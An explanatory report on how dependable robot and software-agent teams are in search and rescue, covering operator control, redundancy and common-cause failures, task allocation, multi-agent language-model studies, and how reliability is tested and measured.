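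*Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* argues that larger robot teams need several operators working together. In the study, operators searched a disaster area with 24 robots, either sharing control of all of them or taking separate sectors. Separate sectors make it clear who is responsible for each robot, but one operator may be overloaded while another has little to do. Sharing control evens out the work, but two operators may attend to the same robot, or a robot may get no attention.

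### The Triage Challenge final

Newer evidence comes from the final of DARPA's Triage Challenge, held in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. According to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, which relays an Ars Technica report, the winning team, RoboScout, used drones with colour and thermal cameras to search open ground and three Spot robots to search inside buildings and under vehicles. A camera on a robot's arm estimated heart rate from slight changes in the colour of a person's face, and a 3D camera measured breathing from chest movement.

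In the semi-final, the robots worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, one a daytime tornado at an open-air market and the other a night attack on a military base. According to UA.News, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty in the competition, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who at first seemed stable but were getting worse because of internal bleeding. The team controlled its robots manually for nearly 40% of each run, although they can work autonomously.

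These figures are second-hand. Herschbach, writing for the winning university, gives neither the comparison with medics alone nor the share of manual control. UA.News also does not give the number of casualties, which matters because finding ten out of ten is weaker evidence than finding 100 out of 100.

If the figures are right, they are impressive evidence that robots can help medics, but only indirect evidence that operators help robots, because the comparison was between medics with robots and medics without them. Testing the operators' effect would have required runs in which nobody could steer the robots. The robots also came with their own operators, so part of the improvement may have come from having more people looking for casualties. Herschbach quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying that the challenge had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams,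 but the published comparison doesn't separate the people's contribution from the machines'.

The amount of manual control is still informative because RoboScout had every reason to use whatever worked best. The team steered for a much larger share of the time than the operators in Brisbane had several years earlier. The tasks differed, so this doesn't mean that autonomy got worse. The Brisbane robots only had to get an object into view, while a triage robot has to hold its camera on a person's face and chest, possibly under a car. People may be better than the software at that kind of positioning, though the team may also have steered out of habit or caution.

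Finding every casualty is also only part of the job. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout won the award for the most casualties found in the 2025 round, but Battelle, a research organization, took first place. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said after the final that the teams still need to test their models on data from real trauma patients, because they had trained the models mostly in simulated conditions. Until they do, a medic has good reason to check a robot's assessment before acting on it.

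### Keeping an operator in charge or letting the robots work

The main argument for an operator is that robots sometimes fail in ways that have serious consequences but are easy for a person to fix. The robot in Mission 6 needed a couple of waypoints, and ANYmal 4, in the Subterranean final, needed its supervisor to cancel a fallback. Operators can also use knowledge that the robots lack, such as which part of a building is likely to have people in it. The halfway counts in Brisbane suggest that this kind of direction speeds up a search even when nothing goes wrong.

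Supporters of more autonomy can cite Missions 11 and 12, in which both teams found all 16 objects but the autonomous robots detected the last one almost four minutes sooner. The operator said afterwards that the robots had done exactly what he would have done. They can also argue that the Brisbane results are out of date. Engineers could fix software that fails to create a new task after a narrow passage, and newer systems such as the *SAFARI* inspection robot have needed very few interventions while exploring.

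But each fix removes only a failure engineers already know about, and a collapsed building will produce others. Better software also helps the operator, by making it easier to supervise the robots without steering them. For now, the evidence favours keeping an operator for search in unfamiliar, obstructed places, as long as the radio link works and the operator has enough time and information to help.

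The Brisbane experiment met these conditions unusually well. The researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand, the operators were experts who knew the site, and safety pilots removed much of their worry about damage. An operator in a real disaster might have none of these advantages. Without a reliable link he can't get a robot out of trouble, and a robot that depends on him may spend much of the mission waiting. It is also better to let the robots work on their own when the ground is open and predictable, when the operator already has a backlog of casualties to check, or when he can't see enough to steer safely.

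These conditions can change within minutes, so a team needs to move control back and forth during a mission. In CSIRO's *Human robot alignment* (2026), Dana Kulić, one of the researchers on the Brisbane study, argues that people and robots need a shared and current understanding of each other's limits, the situation, and who does what and when. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) argues that what an operator needs to know changes with the situation, and disputes the common assumption that they should know everything at all times.

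In Brisbane, an operator would have needed to know when a robot had stopped making progress, when a large unexplored area had no robot assigned to it, and when a detector had labelled something as a survivor. Software could alert the operator to each of these, leaving them free to check images the rest of the time. A team could also agree beforehand that the operator will first set a waypoint or a priority area, and use the joystick only if that fails and they have a clear view of the ground.

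## Does adding more robots or software agents make a team more dependable?

A rescue service that cannot improve its robots or their operator can still send more robots. If each robot finds a particular victim with probability p, and the robots fail independently, the chance that at least one of n robots finds the victim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of three robots independently has an 80% chance of finding the victim, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the team succeeds 99.2% of the time.

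Suppose smoke blinds every robot in one out of ten missions, while each robot's overall success rate is still 0.8. Each robot must then succeed in about 89% of the clear missions. A team of three will almost always find the victim in clear air but never in smoke.

| Identical robots | Independent failures | Smoke blinds all of them in one mission in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
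| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 90.0% |

Adding identical robots cannot raise the team above 90%, because the smoke is a common-cause failure, one event that disables several units at once. Engineers who tested a single robot would measure 80% in both cases, so they could not tell from that test how much a spare would help.

The calculation also assumes that every robot searches the same place. Three robots that divide a building between them finish sooner, but only one robot searches each room, so the chance of detection there is 80%.

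Extra looks also produce more false alarms. The earlier detector flags 90% of occupied gaps and 10% of empty ones. In a building where two of 100 gaps hold a person, rescuers can expect about 12 alarms with one robot, but about 29 if they respond to an alarm from any of three robots. If they respond only when at least two robots flag the same gap, they can expect about five alarms, and the expected number of people missed falls from 0.2 with one robot to 0.06. This improvement requires three looks at every gap and depends on the robots making independent errors.

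### Why robots fail together

Copies of a robot usually run the same software, so one software fault can disable them all. Last-second changes sent all of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's tracked robots into the walls, and would have done the same to a spare. Excessive caution can also affect every copy. In simulations in *PA-SaR*, a single robot with a fixed safety margin, which can rule out narrow passages, found all the victims in time in 35% of 500 runs, compared with 82% for a robot that adjusted its margin to the local risk. If two fixed-margin robots failed independently, at least one would succeed 58% of the time. But a second copy would avoid the same passages, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

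When robots share a map, one robot's errors can spread to all the others, as the CERBERUS team found in the Subterranean final. Robots that depend on the same radio relay can all lose contact if it fails.

Different programs can still make the same mistake. The four programs that misjudged the bog in the *ForEnt* data were different versions, but all had learned from the same kind of camera image.

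Adding a robot with a different sensor helps more than adding another identical one. Suppose the three smoke-prone robots get a fourth teammate that listens for voices and finds the victim half of the time, with or without smoke. The team's success rate rises from 89.9% to 94.9%. A fourth identical robot would add only about 0.1 percentage points, even though it performs much better alone than the listening robot. Different body types can help in the same way, since a drone can cross a gap that stops every walking robot.

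A mixed team is harder to maintain, and its sensors will sometimes give conflicting results, as the dogs and the infrared cameras did in La Guaira. The team then has to check again to resolve the conflict.

### Chains of steps

Extra robots make a team more dependable when any one of them can do the job, but they can make it less dependable when all of them have to work. Suppose a rescue has five steps: entering the building, reaching a room, detecting a person, reporting the position and guiding a medic there. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the chance falls to 60%.

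Radio relays form a chain of this kind. Each relay lets the robots go further, but a message that has to pass through four relays, each working 95% of the time, gets through only 81% of the time.

It matters where a team puts its spares. The figures below assume one robot per step and independent failures.

| Arrangement | Robots | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 5 | 77% |
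| A spare for one step | 6 | 81% |
| Two complete teams that work separately | 10 | 95% |
| A spare for every step | 10 | 99% |

Ten robots are more dependable as one team with spares than as two separate teams. Two separate teams can both fail, each at a different step, even when their working robots could together complete every step. The larger team has this advantage only if it is coordinated well enough to notice a failure and get a spare to the right place.

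### Dividing up a search

Many robot teams share out work through auctions. In *PA-SaR*, simulated robots send their observations to a central program, which lists places at the edge of the explored area. It then scores every pairing of a robot with a task:

score = reward × capability − distance − overlap

The reward is higher for rescuing a person than for exploring. Capability is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the robot suits the task, and the overlap penalty grows when other robots are already working nearby. The program assigns the robot-task pair with the highest score, removes that robot and task from the list, and repeats.

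The auction is fast but does not always give the best overall plan. Suppose robot A is 5 metres from a corridor and 8 from a stairwell, while robot B is 6 metres from the corridor and 20 from the stairwell. With equal rewards, the auction sends A to the corridor, because that is the shortest trip, and leaves B with the 20-metre trip. Swapping the tasks would cut the total distance from 25 metres to 14. But each reallocation in the simulation took only about 11 milliseconds, so the program could repeat it whenever the situation changed. It reallocated tasks when a rescue-capable robot found a victim, and after enough smaller problems had accumulated, such as blocked paths or robots that had stopped finding anything new.

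The main experiment used four robots on 216 maps, each with 20 motionless victims and one fire at the start. A mission succeeded if the robots detected every surviving victim within 300 steps.

| Team | Successful missions | Average steps to see 90% of the open area | Overlap (0 = none, 1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 50.5% | 201 | 0.62 |
| Shared map | 75.9% | 153 | 0.46 |
| Shared map and auctions | 91.7% | 151 | 0.36 |

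Sharing a map accounted for nearly all the gain in speed, while the auctions mainly helped the robots find every victim before time ran out. The full system also cut collisions between robots to 1.0 per mission, from 15.6 with no sharing.

The simulated robots had exact data on their own positions and detected every victim in view, so a second look at the same place had little value. Real robots miss people, so a team whose robots detect a victim only 80% of the time may benefit from some of the overlap that these auctions avoid, preferably from a robot with different sensors.

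Coordination gave limited protection against a hazard that affected the whole map. When missions started with ten fires instead of one, the best team's success rate fell from 91.7% to 54.6%. The other two teams fell to 44.4% and 31.9%, so all three rates dropped by about two fifths. The success rate excludes victims killed by the fires, so these figures overstate how many missions located everyone.

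A team can find people faster and still rescue fewer of them. In another *PA-SaR* experiment, all four robots could explore but only one could guide people out. The coordinated team explored faster than the uncoordinated one but rescued an average of 2.2 people out of ten, compared with 2.8. The experiment did not establish why, but one plausible cause is that victims found by the other three robots did not generate rescue tasks for the robot that could guide them out.

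The researchers also varied the number of rescue robots. Without robots, an average of about 1.9 of ten simulated people got out. On a curve fitted to the results, the first two robots added 0.76 rescues, the next two 0.51, the next two 0.26 and the last two only 0.01. Changing how four robots guided people had a larger effect than doubling the number of robots. The average rose from 2.3 rescues to 3.1 when the four robots approached people who weren't following, instead of always leading the way to the exit. The simulated people followed simple behavioural rules, so the exact numbers would not apply to a real evacuation.

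### Losing a link or a robot

The team with no sharing succeeded in 50.5% of missions, compared with 91.7% for the team with a shared map and auctions, which roughly indicates how much a total loss of communications would reduce success. But *PA-SaR* did not test cutting a link or disabling a robot partway through a mission. A team that lost contact midway would keep its earlier map, which should help, but it might also keep following assignments that no longer make sense.

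Robots can keep exploring without a link if each one stores its own map and merges it with the others when they reconnect. The central program in the simulation keeps the last report it processed for each square and gradually lowers its confidence in squares that no robot has checked recently. This works when reports arrive immediately, but if a robot uploaded its stored observations after ten minutes out of range, they could overwrite newer data. A real team should therefore record the time of each observation and which robot made it.

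The harder decision is when to give up on a robot that has gone silent. Suppose a robot has a 15% chance of getting stuck on a trip out of range, and 80% of the robots that don't get stuck return within ten minutes. If a robot isn't back by then, the chance that it is stuck is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 47%

If a robot has been silent for ten minutes, sending a replacement would be unnecessary about half of the time. Waiting another five minutes would raise the probability that the robot is stuck to 90%, assuming 98% of robots that don't get stuck return within 15 minutes, but it would also leave the area unsearched for longer. The replacement could also get stuck on the same obstacle, especially if it is the same model.

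Nair and Tambe describe a similar problem with simulated helicopters that carry cargo through enemy territory. Scouts have to clear a route before the transports can use it safely. Scouts that fly together protect one another, but trouble on one route is less likely to stop the mission if they are split between routes. A transport can replace a lost scout by leaving its cargo behind. However, the transports may not notice that a scout has failed or succeeded, and may wait at the base indefinitely. Nair and Tambe's planner therefore considers possible losses when it first assigns the roles.

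A team with enough spare capacity can still do its job after losing some robots. CERBERUS lost the use of its small drone and one of its four walking robots during the Subterranean final and still won. On the fitted rescue curve, teams that start with six robots make almost as many rescues as teams that start with eight, while teams that start with two make about half a rescue fewer per mission than teams that start with four. These figures are for teams that were smaller from the start, so they leave out the delay and confusion of losing a robot mid-mission.

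### The San Francisco power cut

Robots that work separately can still depend on the same people. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis asked for human help at dark traffic lights, and their requests piled up. The power cut began on 20 December 2025 with a fire at an electrical substation and affected about a third of the city, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025).

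Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 200 cars share five helpers, each car asks for help once every four hours, and each answer takes one minute. The helpers receive 50 requests an hour, which keeps them busy for only a sixth of their time. But if all 200 cars ask at once, the last one waits 40 minutes for its answer. Five helpers are then far too few, even though no car has broken down and no helper has slowed down.

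The explanation that a backlog delayed the cars comes from Waymo. Reuters reports the stalled cars and the pause in service that evening, while Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) repeats the company's account of the confirmation requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks, which the company's statement doesn't mention. More helpers would shorten a backlog but couldn't help a car that had lost its connection.

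Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, this safeguard became a weakness that the cars shared.

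The company decided to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests when the helpers are busiest. It also makes the cars depend on the same information, so an error in it could affect all of them at once.

Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi fleets can handle an earthquake. A rescue team faces a similar problem on a smaller scale when an aftershock fills a building with dust and all its robots request help at once. The number of robots that one person can supervise in normal conditions is a poor guide to how many that person can supervise in such an emergency.

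### Several language-model agents or one?

Researchers can test the effect of team size more cleanly with software agents, because they can repeat exactly the same task and change only how the agents work together. Each agent here is a large language model that reasons about a task and may use tools such as web search. A team uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same total amount.

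Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations on matched budgets. Teams performed anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent. The largest gain came when a central agent coordinated the others on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts. All the teams did worse than a single agent at planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, so their value may shrink as models improve. The study's statistical model of these patterns explained only 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

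In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested models on questions that require linking several facts. They limited the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the models could use for reasoning. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Reasoning budget | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents debating |
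|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams won only at the smallest budget, which left almost no room for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything one agent can read, and M is a message written from C, then

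I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. In practice, an agent may use that material badly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, the sequence of agents did better than the single agent. At 30%, the single agent was still ahead.

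In the study, the single agent and the sequence of agents often failed on the same questions. On 1,175 questions with one of the models, the single agent was right 33% of the time and the sequence 29%. If their errors had been independent, at least one would have been right on 52% of the questions, but the actual figure was 39%. The errors overlapped because both used the same model and many of the questions were hard. Even always picking the better answer would therefore have improved accuracy much less than the formula for spares predicts.

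All of this evidence comes from software tasks, and Tran and Kiela tested only text questions with models from 2025. Their theorem also assumes that one agent could read everything. A robot in the east wing of a building can't see the west wing, so a second robot there adds information the first can't get. The argument for a single agent is stronger once the robots have sent back their data and a program has to interpret it.

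### How errors spread between agents

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a team in which any single error spoils the result. If n agents make independent errors, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. For example, a team of three agents that each fail 5% of the time fails about 14% of the time. If a checker catches 70% of their errors, the team's failure rate drops to 4.4%. The same checker would cut a single agent's failure rate to 1.5%, so the benefit comes from the checking, not the size of the team.

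Kim and colleagues found that errors in the agents' step-by-step records multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and by 4.4 when a central agent checked them. These factors don't measure the increase in failed tasks, because under the simple limit a 17.2-fold increase would require at least 18 agents. The lower factor with a central agent still supports central checking.

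*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their origins to find out how errors spread. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five steps after the original error. In one set of runs, misread observations spread further than invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5, although there were only ten misreadings. This would be worrying in a robot team, where most information starts as an observation.

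In 90% of 29 failed runs of one system, the record contained evidence that the agents could have used to correct the error, but none of them used it. The coordinating agent also noticed when the team was repeating steps without making progress, but it rarely responded effectively. A central checker therefore helps only if it can change the plan.

Some measurements may exaggerate how much errors spread between agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic scoring program that penalized agents who mentioned a teammate's mistake as if the mistake were their own.

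Repetition makes false beliefs harder to remove. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents treat one another's statements as facts, store them without checking and become more confident in them when they see them again. A robot team can make the same mistake with a map if one robot repeats another's report that a passage is clear and the planner counts the repeat as a second observation.

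Recording where each claim came from would prevent this double counting. A search team's robots could also explore separately but send their original images and readings, along with their conclusions, to one program that can compare them all. When the radio link is too weak for images, the program can work from the robots' summaries, but it should treat them as provisional until it has the images.

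## How can dependability be measured when no two missions are alike?

Engineers have to combine several kinds of test, each of which leaves something out, because they can't send two rescue teams into the same collapsed building in the same state. Software agents are easier to compare, since researchers can give a single agent and a team of agents exactly the same questions.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
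|---|---|---|
| Standard apparatus | How often a robot completes one defined task, compared with other robots | Surprises, and most combinations of problems |
| Simulation | Results of thousands of missions, including ones that would wreck a real robot | Anything the programmers didn't model |
| Contest | How whole teams cope with an unfamiliar course under time pressure | Failure rates, since each team gets only a few runs |
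| Field exercise | How robots fit in with rescuers and their procedures | Exact repetition, and real danger |
| Records of use | How well systems do the work people actually give them | Work that people didn't trust them with |

### Standard tests for response robots

The best-known standard tests come from NIST and ASTM International, a standards organization whose committee E54 covers homeland security. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* describes more than 50 test methods for remotely operated ground, aerial and maritime robots. Each method has a procedure, a metric, a definition of failure and an apparatus that laboratories can build cheaply. The tests are "not intended to surprise anybody", so operators should practise beforehand.

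In one test from NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), the operator drives a robot along a 24-metre rope, keeping the rope underneath it the whole way. A lap doesn't count if the rope becomes visible beside the robot, if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator, or if the robot disturbs the course enough to need a reset. NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* adds that an expert should operate the robot out of sight and hearing. Nobody should change the robot's configuration during the suite either, so a developer can't remove a heavy arm for the speed test and put it back for the lifting test.

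The usual goal is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot meets it by completing 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three, and testers continue past 10 only if there are faults. A robot whose true success rate is exactly 80% completes 10 repetitions without a fault 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The option to continue to 20 or 30 repetitions raises its total chance of passing to 19.5%, just below the 20% that 80% confidence allows.

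| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% |

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a robot that succeeds much more than 80% of the time. But the result applies to only one task. If a mission consists of five independent tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the robot will complete all five only 33% of the time.

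NIST first varies conditions such as lighting and wetness one at a time, then has robots perform combinations of tests, such as reaching for objects while standing on uneven ramps (*Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, 2022). Contests combine more tasks. In one described by RoboCup (2021), robots had to cross this kind of terrain in a 400-square-metre maze while searching for simulated victims and making maps. These tests mostly measure a robot and a skilled operator together, so they give limited information about autonomous robots.

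### What a few clean trials can show

Suppose a robot fails in a share f of its missions, and that the missions are independent. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
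|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

SANDO's collision rate could therefore still be as high as 22%, even though it flew 12 times without a collision. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 trials without a failure, which is more than 37 eight-hour days if each trial lasts an hour and resetting the course takes no time. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. The same approximation works for hours, so a team needs about 60 hours without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in 20 hours.

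Engineers may know more about a robot than they learned from its last 12 trials. For example, they may have tested its motors separately and worked with similar machines for years. This is a good reason to accept fewer trials under familiar conditions, but a much weaker one in a collapsed building, where the conditions behind the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### Many runs on one course

Suppose a robot always succeeds on 80% of courses and always fails on the other 20%, which have stairs it can't climb. An engineer picks one course at random and runs the robot on it 299 times. If the robot never fails, which has an 80% chance of happening, the engineer reports 99% success when the true rate is 80%. Running the robot once on each of twelve different courses, also chosen at random, would reveal a failure 93% of the time.

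Software tests suggest how large this effect can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each AI agent six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

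Statisticians describe this with ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. With m runs per task, N runs in total are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If GPT-5 succeeded half of the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 0.67, and 60 runs spread over ten tasks would be worth only 14. If a robot's results varied as much between courses, 12 runs on one course would be worth fewer than two runs on different courses.

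Comparisons between robots can also depend on which missions are used to test them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, warns that the ranking of software agents can change with the sample of tasks. Similarly, a tracked robot might outperform a walking robot on gravel but do worse on stairs.

The US Army faced this problem in Hawaii in November 2026, when soldiers tested ground vehicles from six companies for carrying supplies and casualties. Some vehicles couldn't handle the terrain or were too top-heavy to stay stable. The news site MeriTalk quotes an Army official who thinks a vehicle that struggles in the Hawaiian jungle could still be useful in Europe. A vehicle that did well in Hawaii might fail in the Arctic, because batteries perform worse in the cold.

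The companies then had about 45 days to improve their vehicles before another assessment. This is a sensible way to develop a robot, but the Hawaii results will not describe the improved vehicles. Each important change to hardware or software weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

Testing a robot on more courses helps only if they resemble the places where it will work. Nobody can draw a random sample of future disasters, so engineers have to choose the courses by judgement. They should at least state the range of conditions they covered, including the steepest slope, the narrowest gap and the weakest radio signal.

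### Raising the success bar

A success rate that is good enough for scouting an empty corridor may be far too low for carrying a casualty. The required rate greatly affects how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could measure reliably. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

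METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If the two horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, the fitted odds of success on a task of t hours are 16/t to 1. The horizon is then 1.8 hours at 90% success, 51 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%.

The last value is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AI agents hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. The simple curve therefore fits badly in the range where the 99% horizon seems to lie.

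Estimates at the upper end are also uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people 8 hours or longer. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the growth trend was much more stable.

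METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The new suite also includes tasks that require judgement. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

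Agents tend to have lower success rates in actual use than in tests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs the models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

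Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR's human testers are new to each project and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. The rest seems to come from clean, well-specified tasks being easier than ordinary work. A rescue team should also expect performance to drop between a test course and a real site, though nobody can infer the size of that drop from results on office software.

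### Consistency

Two agents that each succeed half of the time can behave very differently. One may always succeed at the same half of its tasks, while the other succeeds half of the time at every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish them with a consistency score, which is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The first agent scores 1. The second would score close to 0 over a very large number of runs, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average, because some tasks will happen to go mostly well or mostly badly.

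| Three attempts at a randomly chosen task | Always the same half | Half of the time at every task |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 50% | 87.5% |
| Three successes | 50% | 12.5% |

The inconsistent agent is more useful when a failed attempt does little harm and someone can tell that it failed. In rubble, where a failed attempt may destroy or strand the robot, a team would usually prefer the consistent agent, as long as the team knows which sites the robot can handle.

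Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The models were released over about two years, during which accuracy rose much more than reliability. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the assistant tasks they had not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures. A robot needs to make that distinction to decide when to ask for help.

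The study covered software agents on two sets of tasks and didn't include the newest models, but its method would suit robots well. Running a robot five times on each of six courses would show whether it fails occasionally on every course or always on the same one, which a single success rate can't show.

### Deliberate stress

In a stress test, engineers make conditions worse on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues made software tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded instructions. They divided each agent's accuracy under stress by its normal accuracy, capping the score at 1. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Testers should also vary things that seem harmless, since developers are less likely to have prepared for them.

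The ratio can mislead when reported without the original accuracy. A robot whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that stays at 20% scores 1.

A field team can run the same kind of test by changing conditions mid-mission, as DARPA did with the passage that closed behind a robot. The testers might cut the radio link, switch off one robot or fill a corridor with smoke, without telling the operators when. They should also run the course without the disturbance, and vary which run comes first, because people learn the course. NIST's tests, which have no surprises, are better for comparing machines, but they don't show how a team recovers from a surprise.

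The number of tests grows quickly when problems are combined. With five possible problems, such as darkness, smoke, a wet floor, weak radio and a missing robot, testing a normal run and each problem alone takes six settings. Testing every combination takes 32 settings, or 320 runs with ten repetitions each. A compromise is to use six settings chosen so that every pair of problems occurs together at least once. This can reveal that a pair is harmful, but testers would need further runs to identify which one.

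Simulation makes rare failures easier to find. If a failure happens in one mission out of 10,000, engineers need to run about 30,000 random missions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A search program can find it sooner by making small changes to a simulated mission, such as moving an obstacle or delaying a message, and keeping those that bring the robot closer to a collision.

Searching for missions in which a robot fails shows how it can fail but not how often it will. Suppose a robot fails in 40% of smoky missions and 1% of clear ones, and half of the test missions have smoke. It will fail in about 20% of the tests. If only 1% of real missions have smoke, the expected failure rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%, or 1.4%. If 10% have smoke, it is 4.9%. Since nobody knows how common smoke will be at the next disaster, engineers should report the two failure rates separately.

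### Comparing simulation with the field

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same courses in simulation and with real robots, though a few real runs can reveal errors more easily than they can confirm accuracy. If the simulator predicts 90% success but the real robot succeeds in only 7 of 12 runs, the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic, because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If the robot succeeds in 10 of 12 runs, the result is consistent with the prediction, but a robot with a true rate of 60% would do at least that well 8% of the time.

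Measurements made during each run help, because a run gives only one success or failure but thousands of readings of position, speed and distance. Researchers could, for example, add the location errors from SANDO's collision-free flights to the simulator and repeat the missions.

Comparisons between methods may carry over from simulation to physical trials better than absolute results do. In the CSIRO study of help requests, the learned policy outperformed the fixed rule by 14% both in simulation with novice operators and in the physical trial, although the robot explored about three times as much ground in the trial. The match is partly luck with only 20 participants, but it is still some evidence that the simulator was good enough to choose between the two methods, though not to predict how much ground a robot would cover.

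### Measuring the whole team

Coverage is the share of an area that a team has searched, or the share of targets it has found. In NIST's maze tests from about 2011, 16 robots found between 65% and 100% of 20 targets, but their operators identified between 26% and 100% of the targets the robots found. A robot that found 90% of the targets, with a third of those identified, would have given rescuers useful information on only 30%. Coverage should therefore be reported with the share of found targets that the team identified.

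Recovery time is the time from the start of a problem until the robot is working again. An average is misleading if it leaves out robots that never recover. If nine robots recover in 20 seconds each and a tenth robot stays stuck until the mission ends, the average recovery time of 20 seconds excludes the most important event. The median time and the number of robots that never recovered are more informative.

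Interventions per hour are easy to count, but an operator can reduce the number by neglecting the robots. The count also leaves out duration, even though ten five-second corrections take much less of an operator's time than ten minutes at the joystick. A team should therefore report how long each intervention lasted and, as far as it can tell, whether it was necessary.

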